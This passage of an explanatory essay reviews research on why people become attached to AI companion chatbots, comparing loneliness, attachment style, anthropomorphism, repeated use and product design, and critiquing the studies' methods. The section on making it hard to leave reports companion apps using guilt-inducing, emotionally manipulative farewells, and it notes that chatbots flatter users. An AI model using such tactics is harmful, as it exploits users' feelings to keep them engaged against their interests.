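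This view would also fit Greenwood and Christopher Long's finding that parasocial relationships were stronger both among people who tended to feel lonely when alone and among people who enjoyed solitude as a chance for diversion or personal growth. Studies also fairly consistently find stronger bonds among people with a high need to belong. Some of these people satisfy that need very well, and Greenwood and Aldoukhov point out that the standard measure doesn't separate them from people whose need goes unmet. A man with a strong need to belong and many friends may bond with television characters for the same reason he made those friends.

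After reviewing this evidence, Greenwood and Aldoukhov still give "a qualified yes" when they ask whether people with social or emotional deficits bond more strongly with media figures. They rely partly on studies of anxious attachment and marginalised groups, and partly on newer platforms where performers can reply to their audiences. So the null result for loneliness in general does not settle the question, even for media figures.

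### Followers who are doing well

Research on influencers mostly suggests that people with stronger one-sided bonds are doing better than others. One might expect the opposite if people formed these bonds mainly because their lives lacked something. In the 52 results that Li and colleagues pooled, the good outcome most closely linked to parasocial engagement was well-being (a correlation of 0.42), and the bad outcome most closely linked to it was problematic social media use, such as addiction to YouTube (0.33).

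These figures show that a bond with an influencer is not in itself a sign of an unhappy life, but they are weak evidence about who forms such a bond. Fourteen of the 17 studies were cross-sectional surveys, which measure everything at one time, so a lonely follower whom an influencer had cheered up might report the same strong bond and high well-being as a contented follower. We also can't tell from the pooled figures whether the people with greater well-being are the same people who overuse social media.

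Li and colleagues planned to include loneliness as one of their main outcomes, but none of the 17 studies measured it as an outcome. It appeared only as a control variable, so their work cannot replace the older research on lonely viewers.

The correlation also depended heavily on what researchers measured and where. Across all outcomes, it was 0.56 for parasocial interaction, the momentary sense of contact, but only 0.22 for parasocial relationships, the relevant measure for lasting bonds. It was 0.61 in studies from Eastern countries and 0.29 in studies from Western ones. Results for positive outcomes varied so much that the true correlation in a new, similar study could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and 0.8. An average of 0.38 is therefore a poor guide to any particular group of followers, let alone to users of chatbots.

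### From media figures to chatbots

AI companions reply to their users, and many remember what users have said and adapt to them. It isn't obvious whether this makes the extension view more or less plausible.

Talking to a chatbot takes more of the skills people use with their friends than watching television does. A viewer can grow fond of a newsreader without saying a word, but someone using a companion has to tell it things, ask questions and keep a conversation going. People who enjoy doing this with friends may enjoy it with a chatbot too. If the chatbot remembers last week's conversation, they can also build on it, as they would in a friendship. Perhaps Tomas's companion became important to him because he put as much into their conversations as he does with his friends.

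The Panksepp-Jakobson hypothesis also suggests that findings about viewers should carry over to chatbot users. If a face on a screen is enough to engage people's ordinary social responses, a partner that answers them personally, as a chatbot can in every message, should do so more strongly. An experiment on the streaming site Twitch, which Tilo Hartmann describes in Forster's handbook, gives this some support. A streamer thanked viewers by username, thanked them as a group or did not address them. Viewers felt most involved in a two-way exchange when the streamer used their names, and least involved when the streamer did not address them.

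But the features that make a chatbot more like a friend also make it a better substitute for one. Lonely viewers may have wanted company from television but got too little to form a bond. Discussing their null result, Wang and colleagues suggested that students had newer technology that might meet their social needs better than television could. A patient chatbot also makes weak social skills less of an obstacle. If lonely people have a stronger motive to bond but less ability, an easier partner could make them more likely than others to become attached, which would support the compensation view.

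Fandom is also social, since people discuss a series at work, watch it with their families and join fan groups. This may help sociable people form bonds with media figures, because their friends keep bringing those figures up. Conversations with an AI companion are usually private, so its users would lack this encouragement. The absence of a link between loneliness and bonds with celebrities might therefore be due to the social side of fandom, which chatbot use mostly lacks.

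There is some evidence that loneliness matters more when performers can respond. Greenwood and Aldoukhov conclude that it predicts parasocial relationships more reliably on interactive platforms than on television. In a study of viewers in several countries, for example, both loneliness and social anxiety predicted stronger bonds with a favourite YouTuber. So the null results from television may not hold for chatbots. But viewers of a YouTuber or streamer can also talk to one another, and lonely people may come for that company, which an AI companion doesn't offer.

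Studies of AI companions have found partnered and securely attached people among the users, but this by itself doesn't show that being sociable makes attachment more likely. A stronger test would compare more and less sociable people who have had the same opportunity to become attached. The closest result in research on media figures comes from Caitlin McLaughlin and Donghee Yvette Wohn's survey of people who watch live streamers. Lonelier viewers had stronger parasocial relationships with a streamer, as the compensation view predicts, and so did more extraverted viewers, as the extension view predicts. But lonelier viewers had less of a sense of interacting with the streamer while watching. If chatbot users are similar, lonely but outgoing people may be the most likely to become attached, since they have both a reason to look for company and the habit of making friends.

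## The view that personal dispositions decide

According to the disposition view, loneliness gives people a reason to look for company, and lasting traits determine whether they will accept it from a machine. For example, two colleagues who move to the same unfamiliar city may be equally lonely two months later. One phones her sister most evenings. The other phones a friend, worries for an hour afterwards that he talked too much, and then tells a chatbot about it. The view attributes this difference to their traits.

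A trait could affect who becomes attached to an AI companion in two ways. Loneliness could lead to attachment only in people who have the trait, which statisticians call moderation. Or the trait could make people more likely to become attached however lonely they are. Defenders of the dispositional view usually have moderation in mind, but much of their evidence concerns the second possibility.

### Why a chatbot might suit anxious and avoidant people

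People with an anxious attachment style need a lot of reassurance and may take a slow reply as the start of a rejection. An AI companion replies within seconds at any hour, and its replies stay warm however often the person asks for reassurance. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang argue that anxious people whose needs go unmet look for substitutes, and often choose nonhuman ones because these seem more reliable.

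Avoidant people dislike depending on anyone, but a companion may still appeal to them. Perhaps what they dislike is the burdens of closeness, such as obligations to the other person or the risk of being judged. Someone can close an app in the middle of a conversation without explaining why. Ciriello and colleagues cite research in which avoidant people felt more intimacy when an interaction carried no such risk. They use the term "ambivalent" for people who are both anxious and avoidant, and who tend to seek closeness and then back away from it. A companion lets these people choose how close to be each day.

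This account is suspiciously flexible, since it explains anxious people's bonds by their craving for closeness and avoidant people's bonds by their fear of it. But it does predict that secure people will differ from both groups, because they can turn to other people when they are lonely. Ciriello and colleagues also made a riskier prediction, that loneliness would matter more for avoidant users than for anxious ones.

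Users also have less control than they think, as Tomas found when an update changed his companion. This should trouble anxious people most. Ciriello and colleagues cite an experiment by Gillath and others in which cues that made people feel secure raised their trust in AI, and cues that made them feel anxious lowered it.

### Loneliness and intimacy among 277 companion users

Ciriello and colleagues surveyed 277 active users of AI companions, whom they recruited mainly from online communities devoted to Replika. More than half talked to their companion several times a day, 72% had used it for at least three months, and 37% were married or had a partner. When asked what the companion was to them, 35% chose "friend" and 26% chose "romantic partner", though respondents could choose more than one answer.

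Respondents answered every question on a seven-point scale. Six questions measured loneliness, such as how often they felt left out. Twelve statements about romantic partners measured anxiety and avoidance. Another five measured intimacy, including "My AI companion cares deeply for me". None of these five is about missing the companion or being unable to replace it, so intimacy here differs from an attachment bond.

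Across the whole sample, lonelier users reported slightly more intimacy (coefficient 0.134). A user one standard deviation lonelier than another of the same age and sex would report about 0.13 standard deviations more intimacy. Age had a coefficient twice as large (0.270). Loneliness, age and sex together accounted for only 7.6% of the variation in intimacy.

The researchers then let the link between loneliness and intimacy differ between secure and insecure users, which raised the figure to 12.5%. A further analysis separated the three insecure styles and accounted for 18.5%.

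| Users | Approximate number | Link between loneliness and intimacy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 153 | −0.169 | −0.364 to 0.026 |
| All insecure | 124 | 0.248 | 0.127 to 0.368 |
| Avoidant | 28 | 0.374 | 0.058 to 0.689 |
| Anxious | 50 | 0.097 | −0.071 to 0.265 |
| Ambivalent | 46 | 0.262 | 0.055 to 0.468 |

Ciriello and colleagues conclude that loneliness goes with less intimacy among secure users, and they call this a paradox. The survey does not establish this, because the interval for secure users includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no link. The difference between secure and insecure users is much better supported, since their intervals do not overlap. That difference is enough for the disposition view, which requires only that loneliness draw secure people to their companions less than it draws others, not that it push them away.

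The result for avoidant users comes from about 28 people. Its interval ranges from almost no link to a strong one, and a few unusual respondents could have changed the result substantially. The interval also overlaps with the one for anxious users, so the predicted order of the two groups remains unproven.

A strong link between loneliness and intimacy in a group also doesn't mean that the group has strong bonds. Suppose avoidant users' intimacy scores rise from 3 to 5 as they get lonelier, while anxious users score 6 however lonely they are. Loneliness would be linked to intimacy only among the avoidant users, but the anxious users would still feel closer to their companions.

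It is also unclear how Ciriello and colleagues classed 55.2% of their sample as secure. They describe their method as a median split, which divides people at the middle score so that about half count as high and half as low. People counted as secure if they were low on both anxiety and avoidance. About a quarter of the sample would meet that standard if the two scores were unrelated, and only about half would even if they were perfectly related, unless many people had tied scores. The researchers may have used a different dividing line, such as the midpoint of the seven-point scale.

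Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, applied median splits to a similar questionnaire and classed 27.4% of their participants as secure. With such a strict cutoff, many of the secure users in the companion survey would have counted as insecure, and the difference between the groups might have been larger or smaller. Ciriello and colleagues note that their proportions resemble those in the general population, but this means little because the proportions depend on the cutoff. They could have avoided the problem by analysing the anxiety and avoidance scores directly instead of dividing people into types.

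All the answers also came from the users themselves, at a single point in time, and Ciriello and colleagues accept that the intimacy could have come before the loneliness. Months with an undemanding companion might change how a person answers questions about romantic partners. If so, the supposed trait would be partly a result of the bond.

### Older users

Age was the stronger predictor in the companion survey, and it isn't a personality trait. In the analysis that separated secure from insecure users, each additional year of age was associated with 0.022 points more intimacy on the seven-point scale, so a user 20 years older than another would report about 0.44 points more. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that as people grow older, they come to prefer emotionally meaningful relationships that demand little effort. But the average respondent was 37, so the survey is better evidence about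 middle-aged users than about people of Edith's age.

Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, found the opposite pattern among 361 American chatbot users. Those aged 18 to 24 rated chatbots more comforting than those aged 48 to 54 did (3.50 versus 3.11 out of 7). Differences between the samples may explain the disagreement. A 50-year-old in an online community for Replika users is probably less typical of their age group than a 20-year-old member, and may have joined because the companion already mattered a great deal to them.

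### Anxious users of general chatbots

Most people who talk to chatbots use general assistants, and among them attachment anxiety seems to matter more than avoidance. Wang and colleagues surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25. More anxious people reported more emotional engagement, such as feeling understood by ChatGPT or relieved after discussing personal matters with it (a coefficient of 0.43). Avoidance was not associated with engagement (0.01). Anxious users also trusted the information ChatGPT gave them more (0.27), while avoidant users trusted it less (−0.15). The result for anxious users seems to conflict with the experiment in which anxiety cues lowered trust, though a passing feeling of anxiety may affect trust differently from an anxious attachment style.

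Wang and colleagues also had 105 usable chat histories, so they did not have to rely entirely on self-reports. Anxious users did not send more messages, but their messages contained more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31). The team then read 100 messages from highly anxious users and 100 from highly avoidant ones. Most were about homework or technical problems. About 13% of the anxious users' messages were self-expression, compared with 7% of the avoidant users'. One anxious user, for example, wrote "Can you please love me?", while an avoidant user asked how they would look as a cartoon character.

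These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Ciriello and colleagues, who found the strongest link with loneliness among avoidant users. Wang and colleagues asked whether anxious people engage more, whereas Ciriello and colleagues asked whether loneliness makes more difference to some users than to others. Anxious people might confide in a chatbot whether or not they are lonely, while avoidant people might do so only when they are. Also, the avoidant people in a Replika community are those who found that a companion suited them, and other avoidant people may have left or never tried one.

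Even the role of anxiety varies with what researchers ask. Greenwood and Shang found that anxious people were slightly more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans (a correlation of 0.15). But anxious people did not use chatbots more often, and anxiety was not significantly linked to finding chatbots comforting.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

The other trait defenders emphasise is anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities such as feelings and intentions to things that aren't human. A person who thinks a chatbot understands them may have more reason to confide in it and miss it.

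Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*, proposed that people who lack human company create a sense of it by seeing minds in things that aren't human. In their first study, chronically lonely people attributed more human qualities to gadgets. In two others, making participants feel lonely had similar effects on how they thought about supernatural beings and pets.

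If Epley and colleagues are right, people see minds in machines partly because they are lonely, and this tendency belongs to the compensation view as much as to the disposition view. It would be a separate disposition only if people differed in it for reasons other than loneliness.

Later studies disagree about the link with loneliness. Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, found it again among 178 people, and showed that thinking about a close, supportive relationship made people anthropomorphise less. They found that attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness. But Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) found insufficient evidence that lonelier people anthropomorphise more, whether the object was a gadget, a pet or a supernatural being. Their study was a registered report, in which reviewers approve the methods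 before the researchers collect data, so a disappointing result is less likely to go unpublished. They tested only long-term loneliness, so brief loneliness might still have an effect.

Other findings fit the extension view better. In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, a study of 217 adults, lonelier people anthropomorphised more in the present, but people with more social ties had higher scores for anthropomorphism overall. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others were more likely to see robots as human-like. These mixed results weaken the idea that loneliness makes people see minds in machines. They weaken the disposition view less, because the tendency could be a trait that lonely and sociable people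 share.

### A trial with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed people who had just started using a companion. The study randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished, including 78 in the Replika group.

On average, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, on relationships with family and friends, or on social health, a score based on questions such as whether people felt they belonged in their community. Participants who chatted with Replika wanted company more than the other participants did after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

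Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that the more participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", the more human-like they tended to find Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness on the first day did not predict how human-like they found it (0.03). Those who found Replika more human-like also reported that it had a bigger effect on their social lives, usually for the better.

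The researchers combined these findings into a two-step path. The coefficient from wanting connection to finding Replika human-like was 0.54, and the coefficient from finding it human-like to reported social impact was 0.30. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.16, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.33. People who wanted connection more tended to report a bigger impact, and how human-like they found the chatbot accounted for a little over half of that relationship.

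The trial randomly assigned participants to Replika or word games, which supports the finding of no significant average effect, though a trial of this size could miss a small one. It did not randomly assign how much they wanted company or how human-like they found Replika, so both steps in the path are correlations. The researchers measured the desire for company before participants knew their task, so Replika could not have caused it. But something else, such as a general warmth towards people and machines, might have caused both that desire and the tendency to see Replika as human-like.

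The second step is weaker, because participants rated Replika's human-likeness and its impact in the same surveys. The link between these ratings also appeared among the people playing word games, with almost the same coefficient (0.31). People who attribute a mind to a word game and credit it with improving their family life may simply give generous ratings. In the Replika group, seeing the chatbot as human-like had no significant relationship with social health.

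The desire for company predicted more than loneliness did. This is awkward for the disposition view because the questions were about what people wanted at that moment, and a temporary need fits the compensation view at least as well. However, the researchers also tested 29 characteristics as predictors of how human-like participants found Replika. The more conservative of their two statistical models kept six, five of which were attitudes to AI or beliefs about it. The relevant disposition may have more to do with how people think about machines than with how they handle closeness.

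The trial did not measure attachment bonds directly. Four weeks after it ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app, while 40 of 65 people who had played word games had kept playing them. Most people given a companion they had not sought therefore gave it up easily, as one would expect if only some people are disposed to bond. But Guingrich and Graziano do not report whether the 14 were the ones who had wanted company or found Replika human-like.

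### Attachment anxiety and problematic use

Heng and Zhang studied attachment anxiety and anthropomorphism in a survey of 504 Chinese users of conversational AI, whose average age was 22 or 23. People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use (a correlation of 0.475) and stronger emotional attachment to the AI (0.502). The link between anxiety and emotional attachment was stronger among people who tended to see AI as human-like. The disposition view predicts this sort of pattern, in which one trait increases the effect of another, but the survey did not measure loneliness.

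Heng and Zhang propose that anxious people become attached and then lose control of their use. But attachment and problematic use correlated at 0.799, so the two questionnaires may have measured much the same thing, in which case saying that one leads to the other explains little. Their measure of anthropomorphism included the statement "I think AI is alive", which people might come to agree with after growing fond of a chatbot. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* likewise treats these variables as related but says nobody has shown which comes first.

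Definitions of problematic use also vary. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, identified eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Three defined problematic use in terms of an emotional relationship, and the other five used definitions from addiction research.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, measured problematic use in 114 adults a year after asking them what they wanted from AI. Nine personal characteristics, including earlier loneliness and impulsivity, together accounted for only 14% of the variation in problematic use. Only age was significant, and older people reported more problematic use. But the nine did not include attachment style, and Suh and colleagues call the result inconclusive because their sample was too small to detect small effects. Problematic use was also rare,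 with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

People's motives predicted problematic use better. Those who wanted AI for company, escape, entertainment or practical help all tended to report more problematic use a year later. Their motives were fairly stable (a correlation of 0.75 over the year), so a defender of the disposition view could count them as traits. But someone who says they use AI to feel less lonely is already describing companionship use. Their answer may help researchers predict who will have trouble later without explaining why some lonely people turn to a chatbot and others call a relative.

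## The view that repeated use and product design create attachment

Suh and colleagues found that people who wanted AI for practical help also tended to report more problematic use a year later. The exposure view explains this by saying that people's initial reasons for using a chatbot matter less than how often they return and what the product does to bring them back. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a complaint to her landlord. It answers within seconds, sympathises and offers to draft the next letter. A week later it remembers the landlord's name and asks how the hearing went. After fifty evenings like this, she may miss the chatbot when it is gone, even though she didn't start using it for company.

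On this view, constant availability makes a habit easy to form, and warmth makes it pleasant. An offer or a question at the end of a reply gives the user a reason to send another message. Memory makes the chatbot hard to replace, because a rival product would have no record of the user's earlier conversations.

The strong version of this view is that anyone who uses an AI companion enough will become attached to it. The weak version is that use and design make attachment more likely in all kinds of people, including those who are neither lonely nor anxious, but that some people will never become attached.

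### From first use to reliance

People often start talking to a companion for reasons that have little to do with wanting a relationship. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) lists curiosity, social influence and personal circumstances as the typical reasons, and divides what follows into stages of experimentation, escalation and bonding.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in more detail in *How AI Companionship Develops*. In their account, a user first forms a view of the chatbot, including whether it can think, plan and remember. Conversations then start to feel like contact with somebody. The user engages more, discloses more, and becomes attached and dependent.

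The team first surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI. They measured each step in several ways, which gave 840 possible routes from a first impression to attachment or dependence. Every route was statistically significant except those that ran through the emotional tone of what users disclosed. When the researchers considered the measures together, three stood out: how capable of thinking and acting the companion seemed, how much it felt like a friend, and how engaged the user was.

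The large number of significant results is less impressive than it sounds, because all the answers came from one questionnaire, and someone who is fond of a companion will probably rate it as clever, friendly, absorbing and hard to give up. The routes might then be significant with the steps in any order. Hwang and colleagues checked this by swapping the two middle steps. About half of the routes stopped being significant, which gives some support to the original order, but the rest stayed significant.

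In their second study, users from the first survey talked to a new chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to listen and respond as an AI companion. It could draw on earlier sessions but had no character or backstory. After each session, participants answered the same questions they had answered about their own companions. The table shows how many points lower Study Bot's average rating was than that of their own companions.

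| Measure | Week 1 (110 people) | Week 2 (95) | Week 3 (91) | Week 4 (84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Feels like a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Relationship is intense and irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Would be distressed without it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Hwang and colleagues emphasise that on 16 of the 22 measures, the gap between Study Bot and people's own companions widened and then began to close after week 2. They estimate that Study Bot would have matched the companions on most of these measures after another two to four sessions. They conclude that companionship can develop in as few as four conversations, even with a generic chatbot.

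The figures support a smaller role for repeated use. Participants were almost as attached to Study Bot after one conversation as after four, so repetition could not have produced most of the similarity. Hwang and colleagues call this a carry-over effect, in which people bring to a new chatbot their feelings and expectations about their old one. The two measures closest to an attachment bond, whether the chatbot was irreplaceable and whether its absence would hurt, hardly changed between the first week and the last.

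Dropout may explain some of the recovery after week 2. Twenty-six of the 110 participants had left by week 4, and those who left tended to be less engaged with Study Bot. The average rating could therefore have risen without anyone growing fonder of the bot. Because everyone in the study already used a companion, the results can't show whether repeated use creates a bond in people who never wanted one.

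### Bonds that began by accident

People who started using a chatbot for something other than companionship are a better test of this view. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, then interviewed 15 people from each group. Thirteen of the 15 ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a tool or assistant, but about a third of the 15 had also come to use it for emotional support. One, a 37-year-old father, began with general medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later confided in ChatGPT about how he was coping. Another was a 23-year-old student who felt isolated after moving to a new city.

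These interviews show that practical use can turn into emotional use, but not that repetition caused the change. Both men were in difficulty when the conversations became personal, and Manoli and colleagues found the change especially marked among people going through major upheavals. On the compensation view, ChatGPT was just what was available when they needed someone. Many of the other ChatGPT interviewees used it heavily but resisted emotional conversations, some because they feared becoming dependent. This counts against the strong version of the exposure view.

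*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members. In 10.2% of the posts, a relationship had grown unintentionally out of practical use, while in 6.5% the user had set out to find an AI companion. Posts mentioned relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems (36.7%) more often than relationships with Character.AI (2.6%) or Replika (1.6%).

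More than four-fifths of the posts fell into neither group, so the comparison between accident and intention uses about 250 posts. A language model sorted them, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. Replika users also have their own forums, which may explain why so few appear in this sample. Even in eight forums about companions, only 45% of 5,504 posts concerned the poster's own relationship with a chatbot, according to *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026).

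Top-ranked posts are also the ones that other members enjoyed, and a love story is more fun to read if it starts with using AI for a spreadsheet than with downloading a companion app. People who expect mockery also have a reason to stress that they weren't looking for love. And some stories that sound accidental are only partly accidental. *Technically Love* (2026) includes a Replika user who wanted someone to listen and "ended up falling in love with an AI". That person was looking for company, though not romance, as the compensation view would predict.

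The largest group missing from these posts is people who used ChatGPT for practical tasks, such as spreadsheets, and never became attached. Suppose that ten million people use a chatbot purely as a tool and one in a thousand becomes attached, while 20,000 people look for a companion and one in ten becomes attached. A forum would be full of stories from the 10,000 people who hadn't sought a bond, with only 2,000 people who had, even though those looking for a companion were a hundred times as likely to become attached. Such posts can establish that unsought bonds occur and suggest how they begin, but not how often practical use leads to one.

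### When the product changes

A new version of a chatbot reaches all its users at about the same time, whereas their personalities change slowly, so a sudden rise in attachment after a release would be evidence that design matters. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in 137,154 posts that Reddit users wrote about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. About 2% of the posts (2,926) expressed attachment or companionship. Both these posts and posts about using ChatGPT for therapy became steadily more common from around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

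The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Dai and colleagues allowed trends to change direction only on the dates of 12 major releases, so their method could have assigned a rise that began for some other reason to the nearest release. OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature the month before, which makes it hard to attribute the rise to the new model alone. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect. People also choose what to post, so a topic can become more common on a forum because it has become easier to talk about.

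Emotional use still seems to be a small share of ChatGPT use. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters. The strong version of the exposure view is therefore very hard to defend, since so many people use ChatGPT regularly for other things. This does not rule out the weak version, because a small effect across an enormous number of users would still produce many attached people.

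### Why companions might be unusually easy to bond with

De Freitas argues that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they evoke unusually strong attachment. He compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features: whether they respond to a person, seem to understand the person's feelings, are available on demand, seem to have an inner life, affirm what the person feels, refrain from judging, and appear to need care. In his comparison, only AI companions have all seven, at least to some degree. A good friend, for example, has most of them but is not always available and sometimes disapproves.

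In research that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users answered similar questions and ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. If regular use were enough to create attachment, ChatGPT users should have felt closer to it. The contrast suggests that a product's design matters as well as how much people use it.

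The survey by Manoli and colleagues has a similar pattern. Replika users reported much more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations. The groups differed by only 0.30 standard deviations in loneliness, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they hardly differed in extraversion. Loneliness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference in love.

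Other traits might explain more of the difference in attachment. These people chose their own product, and the Replika users were more inclined to see machines as human-like (by 0.50 standard deviations) and to believe that artificial beings have a spirit (by 0.76). People with such beliefs may choose Replika and might have grown fond of ChatGPT too, or months with Replika may have changed what they believed.

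### Making it hard to leave

De Freitas also proposes that people may keep using a companion because it seems to need their help. Besides an attachment system, people have a caregiving system, which prompts them to help someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. A companion that appears hurt when its user says goodbye triggers that system, so leaving means abandoning a figure that seems to need help as well as giving up a source of comfort. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, a summary of his argument, calls this "the disengagement trap".

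Companies have a motive to make AI companions hard to leave, because companion apps usually make money from engagement. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms in which all five used emotionally manipulative tactics when users tried to leave. One companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist to stop them from going. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) also cites research on companions that act disappointed when users leave, and notes that ordinary chatbots flatter people to seem more likeable.

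The tactics also increased engagement in a sample of the general population. This is some of the better evidence for the exposure view, because it does not depend on studying people who had chosen a companion. But longer engagement does not establish attachment, since someone who gets a guilt-inducing reply might stay for a few more messages out of politeness, curiosity or irritation, and then delete the app.

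De Freitas makes a prediction that could connect the two. If researchers made some users more attached, for instance by having them exchange personal information with a companion over several sessions, guilt-inducing farewells should keep those users talking for longer than others. He also predicts that feeling responsible for a companion helps explain why some people replace human company with it, even after researchers account for the wish for comfort. He suspects that adolescents and older people who have lost those they used to look after are especially vulnerable to such appeals. Edith can replace her chatbot with a radio because the chatbot has never seemed to need her. If an update made it plead with her to stay, she might find it harder to switch off.

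### A trial of use and design

Random assignment makes groups similar on average before they start using a product, so it can separate the product's effects from the characteristics of the people who choose it, which stories and surveys can't do. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment on these questions, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day.

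The researchers varied the mode of interaction (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of AI.

In the current version of the paper, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of voice type or conversation type on any of the four outcomes, even though both the people and the chatbot behaved differently across conditions. If the exposure view is right, an engaging voice and personal conversation should increase dependence, so the result counts against the claim that design creates attachment.

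The trial is only limited evidence against this view. It did not vary memory or the way the chatbot responded when people tried to leave, and four weeks may be too short for differences in design to matter. Since every participant had a chatbot, the trial also could not show whether using one made people more dependent than they would have been without one.

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants largely decided how much to use the chatbot. The trial is therefore no stronger than a survey as evidence that heavy use made people lonelier and more dependent.

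An invented example shows how such a correlation can mislead. Suppose 200 people use a chatbot, and half of them like confiding in machines. Of that half, 40% become dependent, compared with 5% of the others, regardless of how much they use it.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| People who like confiding in machines | 80, of whom 32 become dependent | 20, of whom 8 become dependent |
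| Everyone else | 20, of whom 1 becomes dependent | 80, of whom 4 become dependent |
| Total | 100, of whom 33 become dependent | 100, of whom 12 become dependent |

Heavy users are nearly three times as likely to become dependent, even though using the chatbot more has no effect on anyone. If a researcher had assigned people to heavy or light use by coin toss, about 22 or 23 of every 100 people in each group would have become dependent. A researcher who had asked about confiding could also have compared heavy and light users within each row and found no difference, but that method works only if the researcher thinks to measure the right trait.

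Dependence could also cause heavier use. Someone who can no longer get through a bad evening without a chatbot will open it more often and appear in the data as a heavy user.

### People who were inclined to bond anyway

Supporters of the disposition view will say that the invented example is close to the truth. In their view, people who are ready to bond with a machine enjoy talking to one, so they use it more and become attached. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive were also more emotionally dependent on it. Hwang and colleagues found that people who felt close to their own companion warmed quickly to a new one, which also fits this view. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Living with AI Companions* that more intense early use of Character.AI predicted more companionship use about a year later. This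 fits too, because people inclined to bond might use it intensely from the start.

Most of the people Guingrich and Graziano assigned to Replika in their trial soon gave it up, which is some evidence against the exposure view. But the trial required only ten minutes a day, far less than the hours some Replika users spend, and the people who did keep the app had not chosen it themselves.

Trust and attraction also need not be fixed traits. People may come to trust a chatbot because it has been helpful for weeks. Disposition alone has more trouble explaining the month-long study in which people grew sadder at parting as the relationship got worse, since a stable trait does not by itself make people sadder from one week to the next. Repeated use may make parting harder without improving the relationship.

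Both explanations could be true of the same person. Tomas may have enjoyed his first conversations slightly more than most people do, and so talked for a little longer. The companion then had more information about him, which made the next conversation better and a replacement less appealing. A small difference in temperament could grow into a large difference in attachment over a year, but only with a product that retains information about its users and encourages them to return. A company could then gain many more attached users by changing the design, even if the same kinds of people signed up.

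## How attachment and loneliness are measured

To learn whether a new design had produced more attached users, a company would have to count attached users before and after the change, and the count would depend heavily on what it asked them. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) is a good example. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 4,664 conversations in all. With both the survey and the chats, the researchers could identify companionship use in three ways.

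### Three counts of the same users

When users had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% picked companionship. When they described their relationship with chatbots in a few keywords, 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship.

The wording of the questions accounts for some of the gap. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the companionship option also covered using chatbots to strengthen relationships with other people, so a man who used one to rehearse an apology to his wife could reasonably have picked it. The keyword question gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, and some users may have copied "friend" or "partner", which both suggest companionship.

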